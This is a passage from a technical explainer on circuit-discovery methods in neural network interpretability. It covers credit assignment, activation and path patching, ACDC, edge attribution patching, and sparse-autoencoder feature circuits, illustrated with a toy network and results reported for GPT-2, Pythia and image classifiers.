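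At each split, a part that supplied rᵢ receives the fraction rᵢ / Σr of the credit. If positive and negative parts nearly cancel, Σr is close to 0 and the fractions become very large. UNPACK therefore keeps the absolute value of the denominator at or above 0.8 × Σ|r|. Without this limit, its ranking of input tokens was hardly better than chance in a test on 15 prompts.

We can apply UNPACK to the small network at x = 1 by treating p and q as the neurons of an MLP layer. Neuron p contributed 2 to the output and q contributed −1. UNPACK ignores biases, so it splits both contributions equally between a and b, giving each 1 from p and −1/2 from q, or 1/2 in total. Together with the 2 from c, these add up to the whole output. Gradient times activation instead assigned the 1 that a and b share here to the constant.

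With the limit of 0.8, the denominator at the first split becomes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 instead of 1, so a and b get only about 0.21 each and the remaining 0.58 is lost. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier methods because different rules for passing credit back produce different scores, and nobody can say which rule is right. They argue that two assumptions about the architecture determine the structure of their own graph. That seems right, but the amounts of credit still depend on the rules for passing it back.

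### Checking the numbers against interventions

One of Chen and colleagues' tests of UNPACK concerned edge strength, which they score separately from credit. The score for an edge into a head measures how much the earlier component makes the query-key match vary between positions, since adding the same amount at every position leaves the attention weights unchanged. The score for an edge into an MLP layer is the overall size of what the component adds to the neurons' weighted sums.

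They summed each component's scores over all later heads, and separately over all later MLP layers. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of one of these two groups and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The table gives the rank correlation between the summed score and this drop in prediction quality, calculated within each layer and then averaged, for Pythia models.

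| Model size (parameters) | Components tested | Edges into heads | Edges into MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are strong at every size. But the test was a little easier than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer with scores spread across the range, and well-separated components are easier to rank than similar ones. The test also covers only the total of a component's outgoing edges, so individual edges could be wrong. UNPACK calculates these scores before it passes any credit back, so the correlations don't test the credit.

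Chen and colleagues tested the credit UNPACK assigns against connections that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. In that circuit, Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, and three other kinds of head help detect the repetition. UNPACK can start from any head instead of the output, so Chen and colleagues ran it from the receiving head of each connection on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit.

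| Known connection | Branch | How often UNPACK found it | Median rank without layer 0 | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition → Name Mover | query | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Induction → S-Inhibition | value | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Duplicate Token → S-Inhibition | value | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Previous Token → Induction | key | 98% | 3 | 7 |

UNPACK also distinguished between the query and key branches. The S-Inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, where they appeared 48% of the time. This difference agrees with Wang and colleagues, and a single score per component could not have shown it. The ranks somewhat overstate how well each type of head placed, because each is the rank of the best-placed head of that type. The percentages are for the ranking without layer 0.

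Chen and colleagues also tested the credit that UNPACK assigns to input tokens. On 300 sentences, they erased tokens one at a time, once starting with the most credited and once with the least, and compared how the probability of the predicted word fell. Erasing the most credited tokens first lowered the probability more on every sentence. The average gap between the two orders was 0.085 for UNPACK and 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, an existing method.

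### Credit that does not depend on the task

The known connections rank lower when layer 0 is included because its heads receive a lot of credit. Chen and colleagues suspected that these heads contribute to every prompt, whether or not the task is present. To check, they compared each indirect-object prompt with a matched control in which no name repeats, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". The control has no repetition to detect and no name to suppress, but is otherwise much the same.

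The table shows some of the heads that supply the S-Inhibition heads, with their average share of the credit over 100 pairs of prompts.

| Head | Role in the known circuit | Share on task prompts | Share on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate Token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | none | 6.15% | 7.71% |
| Layer 1, head 4 | none | 3.34% | 4.87% |
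| Layer 0, head 11 | none | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 10 | Duplicate Token | 12.09% | 9.08% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Duplicate Token | 10.82% | 14.65% |

The two heads from the middle layers lose more than 90% of their share of the credit without the repetition, while the layer-0 heads keep most of theirs or gain some. The five strongest layer-0 heads receive about 53% of the credit on task prompts and 58% on the controls, so a graph of the largest contributions to these S-Inhibition heads would consist mainly of parts that do much the same on any prompt. Two heads in layer 1 behave the same way.

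Unit c is a simple example of this. It contributes 2 to the output at both x = 0 and x = 1, and only a comparison of the two runs shows that it has nothing to do with the difference between them. Chen and colleagues similarly liken the layer-0 heads to a bias. A part whose credit stays the same on the controls is not specific to the task, but it can still be essential, as c is. In the Pythia experiments, the components that did the most damage when removed from the input of the MLP layers were mostly early ones.

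The comparison can also make a relevant head look irrelevant. Two of the layer-0 heads in the table are Duplicate Token heads, which Wang and colleagues included in their circuit based on interventions. Their credit hardly depends on whether a name repeats, so someone who kept only the parts whose credit drops on the control prompts would probably discard them. A head can contribute about the same amount on both prompts and still write different information into the residual stream, and the amount of credit does not reflect that difference.

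Matched control prompts are not always available. Chen and colleagues had none when they repeated the check on a published circuit for completing an end year, so they could not use changes in credit to separate the parts that handle the years from those that contribute to any sentence. When they excluded layer 0 and the token embeddings, each of the four known groups of connections they tested had a member among the top four inputs. When they included everything, three of the four groups dropped to around tenth place.

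## How are edges found by intervening on the network?

A part's credit describes the run that took place. To find out what the output would have been if the part had supplied something else, researchers have to make that change and let the network finish its calculation. They usually work with a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but lacks the information the behaviour depends on. They also choose an output measure, m, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

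### Patching a node or a single edge

Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted prompt and zᵤ(x) for the activation of part u on x. For node u, the causal effect from the first section becomes

m(x) − m(x | do(zᵤ = zᵤ(x′))).

Every later part that uses u receives the replacement, so this number combines all the routes from u to the output. To test a single edge from u to v, a researcher gives the replacement only to v. In a transformer this takes one subtraction and one addition, because the input of v is the sum of all earlier outputs:

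patched input of v = normal input of v − zᵤ(x) + zᵤ(x′).

All other components that read directly from u still receive zᵤ(x). The effect of the edge is the resulting drop in m.

Patching an edge can change the output even when patching the whole node does not. In the small network, y = p − q + 2c, and at x = 1 the two inner ReLUs are p = 2 and q = 1. If only p receives the x = 0 value of a, p drops to 1 and y to 2. If only q receives it, q drops to 0 and y rises to 4. If both receive it, the changes cancel and y stays at 3. Patching edges therefore distinguishes a from d, which has no influence on p or q. But no ordinary input gives an output of 4, so the experiment partly shows how the network behaves in states that ordinary inputs never produce.

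Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervened on the weights of image classifiers instead. They removed or weakened the connections leaving a neuron, measured how a class's score changed over many images, and kept the neuron if its removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount. They started at the class and worked back through the network, testing only connections into neurons they had already kept. Removing a connection is the same as sending a zero along it, so unit c would appear in their graph because removing it lowers y by 2 on every input. A significance test also favours steady effects over large ones, and with enough images a tiny effect can pass.

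### Two directions of patching

The replacements described so far put a corrupted value into a clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this by its usual name, noising, and uses it to test whether a part is necessary. The reverse, denoising, puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient.

With x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one, the small network gives different answers in the two directions.

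| Units replaced | Change in y when noising (from 3) | Change in y when denoising (from 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1 |
| b | 0 | +1 |
| a and b | −1 | +1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 |

Someone who noised the hidden units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Denoising identifies both a and b, but each alone raises y by 1 and the two together also raise it by 1, so their separate effects don't sum to their joint effect.

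Denoising can also miss parts that matter. Unit q is active only when a and b are both active, so restoring just one of them in the corrupted run leaves q off, even though noising either one turns it off. Testing parts in pairs would catch both cases, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than 500 million pairs of edges.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues built their circuit in GPT-2 small by noising. The task, as Chen and colleagues word it, is to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues measured the output as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The corrupted sentences had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

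To test whether one head (the sender) affects another part of the model (the receiver), they used a procedure they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted sentence and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the clean sentence again, holding every head at its clean output except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. The MLP layers calculate as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run. The receiver may be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream.
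4. Run the clean sentence once more with only the receiver's value replaced by the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.
5. Compare the logit difference with the normal one, and average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any influence that passes through them, but not influence through MLP layers. An arrow in this circuit therefore means that one head affects another directly or through MLP layers, not through a third head.

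Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backward. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the logit difference by a large amount. These heads, called Name Movers, directed most of their attention to "Alice" (0.59 on average), and a separate test showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Two other heads, called Negative Name Movers, lowered the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to "Alice" and not to "Bob". By path patching into the Name Movers' queries, they found four S-Inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the Name Movers' attention toward the first "Bob". The S-Inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "Bob", and by path patching into their values, the researchers found heads that detect the repetition. Some of these, the Induction heads, depend on Previous Token heads, which the researchers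 found by path patching into the Induction heads' keys.

The finished circuit has 26 heads.

| Kind of head | Number | Role | Receiver in the path-patching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | copy "Alice" to the output | output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to | output |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | take over if the Name Movers are removed | output, after that removal |
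| S-Inhibition | 4 | turn the Name Movers' attention away from "Bob" | Name Mover queries |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | signal that "Bob" is repeated | S-Inhibition values or keys |
| Induction | 4 | give the same signal by way of the word after the first "Bob" | S-Inhibition values or keys |
| Previous Token | 2 | record at that word that "Bob" came before it | Induction keys |

Path patching shows that an influence exists, but further experiments were needed to find out what information it carries. The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both differed. The resulting logit differences roughly followed the formula

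2.31 P + 0.99 T,

where P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is the original, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it names the other person. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, and the model preferred "Bob" about as strongly as it had preferred "Alice".

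### How well the circuit held up

The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when everything else was ablated. But a smaller, 13-head circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers came even closer to the full model, so Wang and colleagues looked for stricter tests.

They called one of these completeness. To test it, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike. This can reveal parts that the circuit is missing. In the small network at x = 1, a circuit containing only a gives the right output of 3 when the other units take their x = 0 values. If we then remove a from both, the circuit's output drops to 2, but the full network still gives 3 because it has b, which the circuit left out.

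When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit did well and the 13-head circuit did noticeably worse. They then chose heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatch reached 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference, and was similar for the smaller circuit. The larger circuit is therefore the better account, but it still lacks parts of the mechanism.

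In a test for unnecessary heads, each of the 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference once a suitable set of other heads was removed. This requirement is lenient because 1% is small and the set could differ for each head.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence like "Alice had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "Bob" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

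A bigger gap is that the circuit contains only attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little damage, but removing every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on MLP layers that the graph does not show.

### Automating the search with ACDC

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated this with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which removes edges one at a time:

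1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Go through the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. All edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values.
4. If this makes the output differ from the full model's by less than τ more than before, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

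The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(G‖H) = Σₜ P_G(t) log(P_G(t) / P_H(t)),

where G is the full model, H is the current subgraph and the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is 0 when the two give every token the same probability. ACDC drops an edge e if

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A higher τ gives a smaller graph, and nothing in the method determines the right value.

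Each test requires running the model again on the whole set of prompts, so the search takes longer when there are more edges. A search for the indirect-object circuit took only 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor because Conmy and colleagues treated each head as having a single input. Larger searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

ACDC produced the 68-edge graph mentioned in the first section for completing an end year, a task known as Greater-Than. For a start year of 1517, the output measure was the total probability of endings above 17 minus that of the others, and the corrupted prompts gave no reason to rule out any ending. All 68 edges belong to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they include all five of its component types. However, Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only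 about a quarter of them.

The choice of measure can also exclude a whole class of parts. If ACDC is set to keep the logit difference high, it will always discard Negative Name Mover heads, because removing one raises the difference. With KL divergence, ACDC can keep these heads, but Conmy and colleagues recovered them only at very low thresholds. One of these runs kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

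Another weakness of ACDC is that the order in which it tests edges can change the graph it returns. We can run it on the small network with x = 1 as the clean input, the change in y as the measure and τ below 1. If ACDC tests a first, it drops a, because replacing a doesn't change y. It then keeps b, because a is already at 0 and replacing b lowers y by 1. It drops c and d, which leaves a single edge, from b to y. If it had tested b first, the only edge would have come from a. Conmy and colleagues found in one of their own experiments that the order of testing affected the result.

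### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. Think of m as a function of the value z that an edge carries. If the patch changes z to z′, the first-order approximation from calculus is

m(z′) ≈ m(z) + (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z.

Here z may be a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The value on an edge from u to v enters v's input as one term of a sum, so the gradient with respect to it equals the gradient with respect to the whole input. The estimated change in m is then

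(zᵤ(x′) − zᵤ(x)) · ∂m/∂(input of v).

This resembles gradient times activation, but uses the change in activation between two prompts instead of the activation itself. Wu and colleagues note that EAP can score all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, on the clean and corrupted prompts, give the activations, and the backward pass gives the gradients for every v.

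The approximation is exact if m changes linearly between z and z′, but saturation can make it badly wrong. At x = 1 in the small network, the gradient of y with respect to a or b is 0, so EAP estimates that replacing both will leave y unchanged, when it actually lowers y by 1. At x = 0, both gradients are 1 (taking the slope just above 0), so EAP estimates that switching both units on will raise y by 2, when it actually raises y by 1.

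EAP-IG reduces this error with integrated gradients, the averaging method from the previous section. The path here runs from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Text cannot be halfway between two words, but the lists of numbers that represent the tokens can be. With x′ and x now standing for those lists, the points are xₖ = x′ + (k/K)(x − x′) for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1, and the score is

(zᵤ(x) − zᵤ(x′)) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂m/∂(input of v), with each gradient calculated at xₖ.

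The scores below treat a change from x = 0 to x = 1 in the small network, where y rises by 1.

| Unit | EAP, gradient at x = 1 | EAP, gradient at x = 0 | EAP-IG, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With many steps, EAP-IG gives the same scores as integrated gradients starting from x = 0, and the total is correct. However, each step needs its own gradient calculation. With K = 5 steps, three of the five points lie on the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, so a and b get 0.6 each and the total is 1.2.

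Patching a in either direction changes y by 0 or 1, so a score of 0.5 does not equal the effect of either patch. Ranking by EAP-IG would still keep both a and b, while noising the units one by one finds neither and ACDC finds only one. To get a graph for a whole task, researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG's scores can still be wrong because it gives every step the same weight, even though an activation may change much more in some steps than in others. Suppose m = z², and z rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1. The gradient is 2z, which averages 1 over the first half and is 2 over the second, so the score is 1.5, although m has risen by only 1. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives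 1 in this example when the steps are small enough. They report that CEAP's graphs vary about as much as EAP-IG's, or less, when they resample the prompts.

Neither method considers how edges act in combination. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a formula for this. If two edges change the same input by δ₁ and δ₂, the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects is approximately

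δ₁ᵀ Q δ₂,

where Q is the table of second derivatives of m, which describe how the gradient itself changes. If this number isn't zero, no pair of independent edge scores can be fully right. The formula holds for small changes, however. At x = 1 in the small network, y is flat around a + b = 2, so Q is 0, but replacing a and b together still lowers y by 1 when neither does so alone.

### Learning which edges to keep

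Other methods give each part or edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and find all the values together by gradient descent. A mask of 1 keeps the clean activation, a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Training rewards matching the full model's output and penalises keeping many parts or edges, and afterwards the masks become 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted Subnetwork Probing, which works this way on nodes, while Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn masks over edges. In the small network at x = 1, keeping only a, keeping only b and setting both masks to 0.5 all give the right output. The masks sum to 1 in each case, so a penalty on their sum would not favour any of the three.

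Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and with a gradient score for nodes that matches attribution patching but ignores the sign. The table shows how well each method separated the edges of manually found circuits from all other edges. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

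| Task | Measure used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Indirect object | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
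| Docstring | logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC is the best of the three methods with KL divergence but is much less reliable with the tasks' own measures. It found the 68-edge Greater-Than graph using the probability difference, a setting in which it scored only 0.461. That graph was a good result at one threshold, and other thresholds gave worse results. The scores somewhat understate performance, because Conmy and colleagues assumed the worst possible performance between the thresholds they tried. They also warn that the manual circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

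In a separate check, they searched for circuits in networks with scrambled weights, which should not contain any. Subnetwork Probing and the gradient score were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find apparent circuits in these networks.

### Methods in use in 2026

EAP-IG is now the usual choice for a new task. Wu and colleagues call it the state of the art, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that one version of it has the best average result on the MIB benchmark. Researchers still use ACDC on models that are small enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues included it, along with EAP, EAP-IG and Subnetwork Probing, in their comparison on small transformers with known circuits.

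Tan and colleagues' own method trains one network on models with known circuits and then applies it to new models. On the ranking scale used above, it had a median score of 0.946 over 16 new cases. A newer form of mask learning, adapted from PGExplainer, scored 0.950. They describe both as competitive with the older methods, but the tests used artificial models, and their own method needs training examples whose true circuits are known.

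In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that makes a model predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" but a thing or event after "The victim was blinded by the". They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and to three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They chose it over EAP-GP, a variant that adapts the path to avoid saturated regions, because EAP-GP is reportedly about five times slower. They tested the chosen edges by denoising, which means putting the edges' clean values into the corrupted run.

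Much of the work went into preparing the prompts. Chen and colleagues object to interventions because every question needs its own corrupted prompt, and some prompts have no suitable one. Punzo and colleagues had this second problem with an existing set of sentence pairs, such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and the same sentence ending in "picture". The two sentences are identical up to the word that the model has to predict, so the clean and corrupted runs would have had the same activations, leaving nothing to patch. They generated 20,000 new pairs and kept 9,532 after removing implausible sentences and those that the models split into tokens differently.

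Recovering 85% of the behaviour took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. The most important nodes were mostly MLP layers, especially the first one. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so an edge into it can show that the layer affects whether the model predicts a person, but not which of its neurons have that effect or what they respond to.

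## How can the nodes be concepts instead of neurons?

An edge into a single neuron is more specific than an edge into a whole MLP layer, but it can be just as hard to interpret. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so an edge from it to a later part could stand for either. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction in a layer's activations and the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three concepts, and gives them directions 120° apart:

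u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

To read a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two numbers by the matching entries of the concept's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only the first concept is present, the layer holds (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, because the ReLU turns −1/2 into 0. If the first two are both present, the layer holds (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The scheme works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But all three concepts affect the first number, so it would make a poor node. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) warns that superposition can undermine explanations based on neurons for this reason.

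A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, describes three other ways a neuron can come to respond to several concepts. In the simplest, two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each of the two neurons responds to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles and there are only as many concepts as neurons. Choosing new axes would be enough to give each of these concepts its own node, whereas superposition requires more nodes than neurons.

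The graph can sometimes separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits such units in ResNet image classifiers into several nodes by finding the part of the earlier layers that drives each meaning.

### Concept graphs of image classifiers

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) build their nodes from image regions. They run 50 images of a class through the network and, at each chosen layer, divide every image into regions with similar activations. They then run each region through the network again with the rest of the image blanked out, and average the region's activations over positions. Clustering these averages groups similar regions, and the centre of each group is a node. In a graph for tow trucks, a node for wheels and a node for asphalt both have edges to a node in a later layer for wheels on the road.

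To weight an edge, they train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images, which gives a direction for that concept. For each region of the later concept, they use a gradient to check whether a small step in this direction would move the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The weight is the share of regions that pass this check. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, since moving closer to the centre reduces the distance.) The weight measures how consistent an influence is, so even a tiny influence gets a weight of 1 if it moves the activations closer for every region.

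Kowal and colleagues checked the nodes by subtracting concept directions from the activations, which lowered accuracy faster than subtracting random directions. To check the edges, they compared the average strength of a concept's paths to the class with the class logits the model produces when shown each of the concept's regions alone, and found a positive correlation. But they summed these logits over all of a concept's regions, so a concept could score highly just because it has many regions. The check also averages over whole paths and doesn't test any particular edge between two concepts.

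Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, object that such a graph leaves open which parts of the network are responsible for a concept. Their own nodes are groups of neurons, where a neuron can be a whole filter. For the class "bee" in the image classifier ResNet50, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect images that the network classifies as bees and cut them into patches of various sizes.
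2. Start from the output neuron for "bee" and find the 50 patches that activate it most. These patches define its concept.
3. Score every neuron in the layer below by integrated gradients over those patches, and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores.
4. Find the 50 top patches for each of these neurons, and cluster them, because a neuron may respond to several kinds of patch.
5. Group neurons that share a kind of patch, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the layers below.

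To weight the edges, they divide each neuron's score by the total absolute score of the neurons kept with it, then add up the results between the members of two groups.

Cao and colleagues identified the three groups in one late layer as pink petals, green background and bees. Most of the pictures that the network wrongly classified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. When they masked the neurons in these groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", while masking random neurons made almost no difference. The pictures whose "bee" logit dropped most when they masked each group showed petals, greenery or bees, as expected.

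This is fairly strong evidence that the network uses flowers and greenery to recognise bees, but weaker evidence that each group handles just one concept, because masking a polysemantic neuron removes all its responses, including any unrelated to petals.

Cao and colleagues also tested their selection of neurons in 15,000 comparisons per layer. Removing the chosen neurons almost always changed a target neuron's top patches more than removing a random set of the same size. The scores used for the edges correlated with this change at above 0.6 for single neurons, but less strongly for larger sets.

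*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) keeps single neurons as nodes and treats a chain of them as the concept. The method starts from neurons that are unusually active on one picture and works forward through the network. It draws an edge between two neurons in neighbouring layers if setting the first to zero greatly lowers the second's activation and the two share more of their most activating images than average. The size of the drop is the edge's weight. A photo of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including one each for sky, flags and a clock.

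The second condition makes circuits easier to read but can exclude real dependencies. A neuron for wheels on the road may depend on a neuron for asphalt, even though few pictures strongly activate both. In a user study, over 90% of the 33 participants found the connections appropriate, but this is less surprising because the method had already used the condition to select neurons with similar pictures.

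The ablation results are more informative. Across four networks, removing the neurons in the circuits lowered the average logit from 18.2 to 9.6. Removing the same number of neurons lowered it to 15.9 when they were chosen at random and to 16.6 when they were chosen from outside the circuits. In a separate ResNet50 test, removing the edges with the highest weights first also made performance worse.

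### Sparse autoencoders

In superposition, an activation can be a sum of several concepts, and a sparse autoencoder is designed to recover them. It consists of an encoder, which turns a layer's list of activations h into a longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W(h − b₀) + b₁)

ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b

W is a table of weights, b₀, b₁ and b are constants, and vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training on many recorded activations adjusts all of these to minimise

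‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ, and the second is the sparsity penalty. An autoencoder may have dozens of features for each number in h, so there are usually many ways to rebuild the same activations, and the penalty favours those that use few features. People have to work out what each feature represents after training, because no one specifies the concepts in advance.

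The penalty can be lower for features that don't match the network's concepts. In the example with three concepts, the sum of u₁ and u₂ is (1/2, √3/2), which also has length 1. The penalty for rebuilding this sum is 2λ with the two separate features, but only λ with a single feature for the pair. If the two concepts sometimes occur together, training may add a feature for the combination. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists two related problems: splitting, where several narrow features each represent part of one concept, and absorption, where a narrow feature replaces a general feature in some of the cases that the general one should cover. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the stronger claim that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to remove polysemanticity, even when they reconstruct the activations well.

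We can build an autoencoder with one feature for the small network by hand. If we ignore the rule about length, the feature's direction is (1, 1, 0, 1) over the units a, b, c and d, and the constant is (0, 0, 1, 0). The feature's activation then equals the input x, and the reconstruction is exact. At x = 1, setting the feature to 0 lowers y from 3 to 2, although setting a or b alone to 0 changes nothing. However, the concept node also includes d, which has no influence on y, and c has no node because it is now part of the constant.

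### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these features as nodes in language models. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the output of each attention layer and MLP layer and to the residual stream after each layer, and write each activation as

h = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε.

Including the error makes the sum exactly h, so the model's output stays the same. Each feature and each error term becomes a node at each token position. A feature node holds a single number, but an error node holds a vector the same length as h.

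They estimate each node's effect from a gradient, as EAP does for edges. Let g be the gradient of the output measure with respect to h, and let a prime mark values from the corrupted prompt. The simplest estimates of the change from patching one node are

feature i: (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(vᵢ · g)

error: (ε′ − ε) · g

These estimates add up to (h′ − h) · g, the estimate for patching the whole activation. Marks and colleagues found them accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too small. In their experiments, they therefore averaged the gradient over ten points as the node's own value moved from corrupted to clean. EAP-IG also averages gradients, but it moves the whole input.

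The estimate for an edge combines how much a change in the earlier node would change the later node with how much that change in the later node would affect the output. Marks and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the largest average effects, using one threshold for nodes and another for edges.

They tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, from "The parents" followed by "are" to sentences where other words separate the subject from its verb. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained, using a model with every node at its average as the baseline. They left the first third of each circuit out of this test because its nodes respond to particular words, which differed between the training and test sentences.

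| Model | Nodes needed with features | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The table gives the approximate number of nodes needed to account for half of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to neurons when the circuits include error nodes, since a single error node can carry as much information as a whole layer's output. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream greatly reduced the model's performance, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers reduced it less.

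Their definition of a neuron also matters, because they count any single number in an activation as a neuron, even one that has not just passed through a nonlinear function. An MLP layer's output is a mixture of its neurons' activations, and nothing in the architecture encourages each number in that mixture to have its own meaning. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found circuits about 100 times smaller using the activations of the neurons inside the MLP layers than using the layers' outputs.

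Features still had a small advantage at that point. That advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that holds the nonlinear parts at their values from the run, much as UNPACK does. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The attention heads kept running normally in this test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. But the large gap in the table can't be due to a general advantage of features over neurons.

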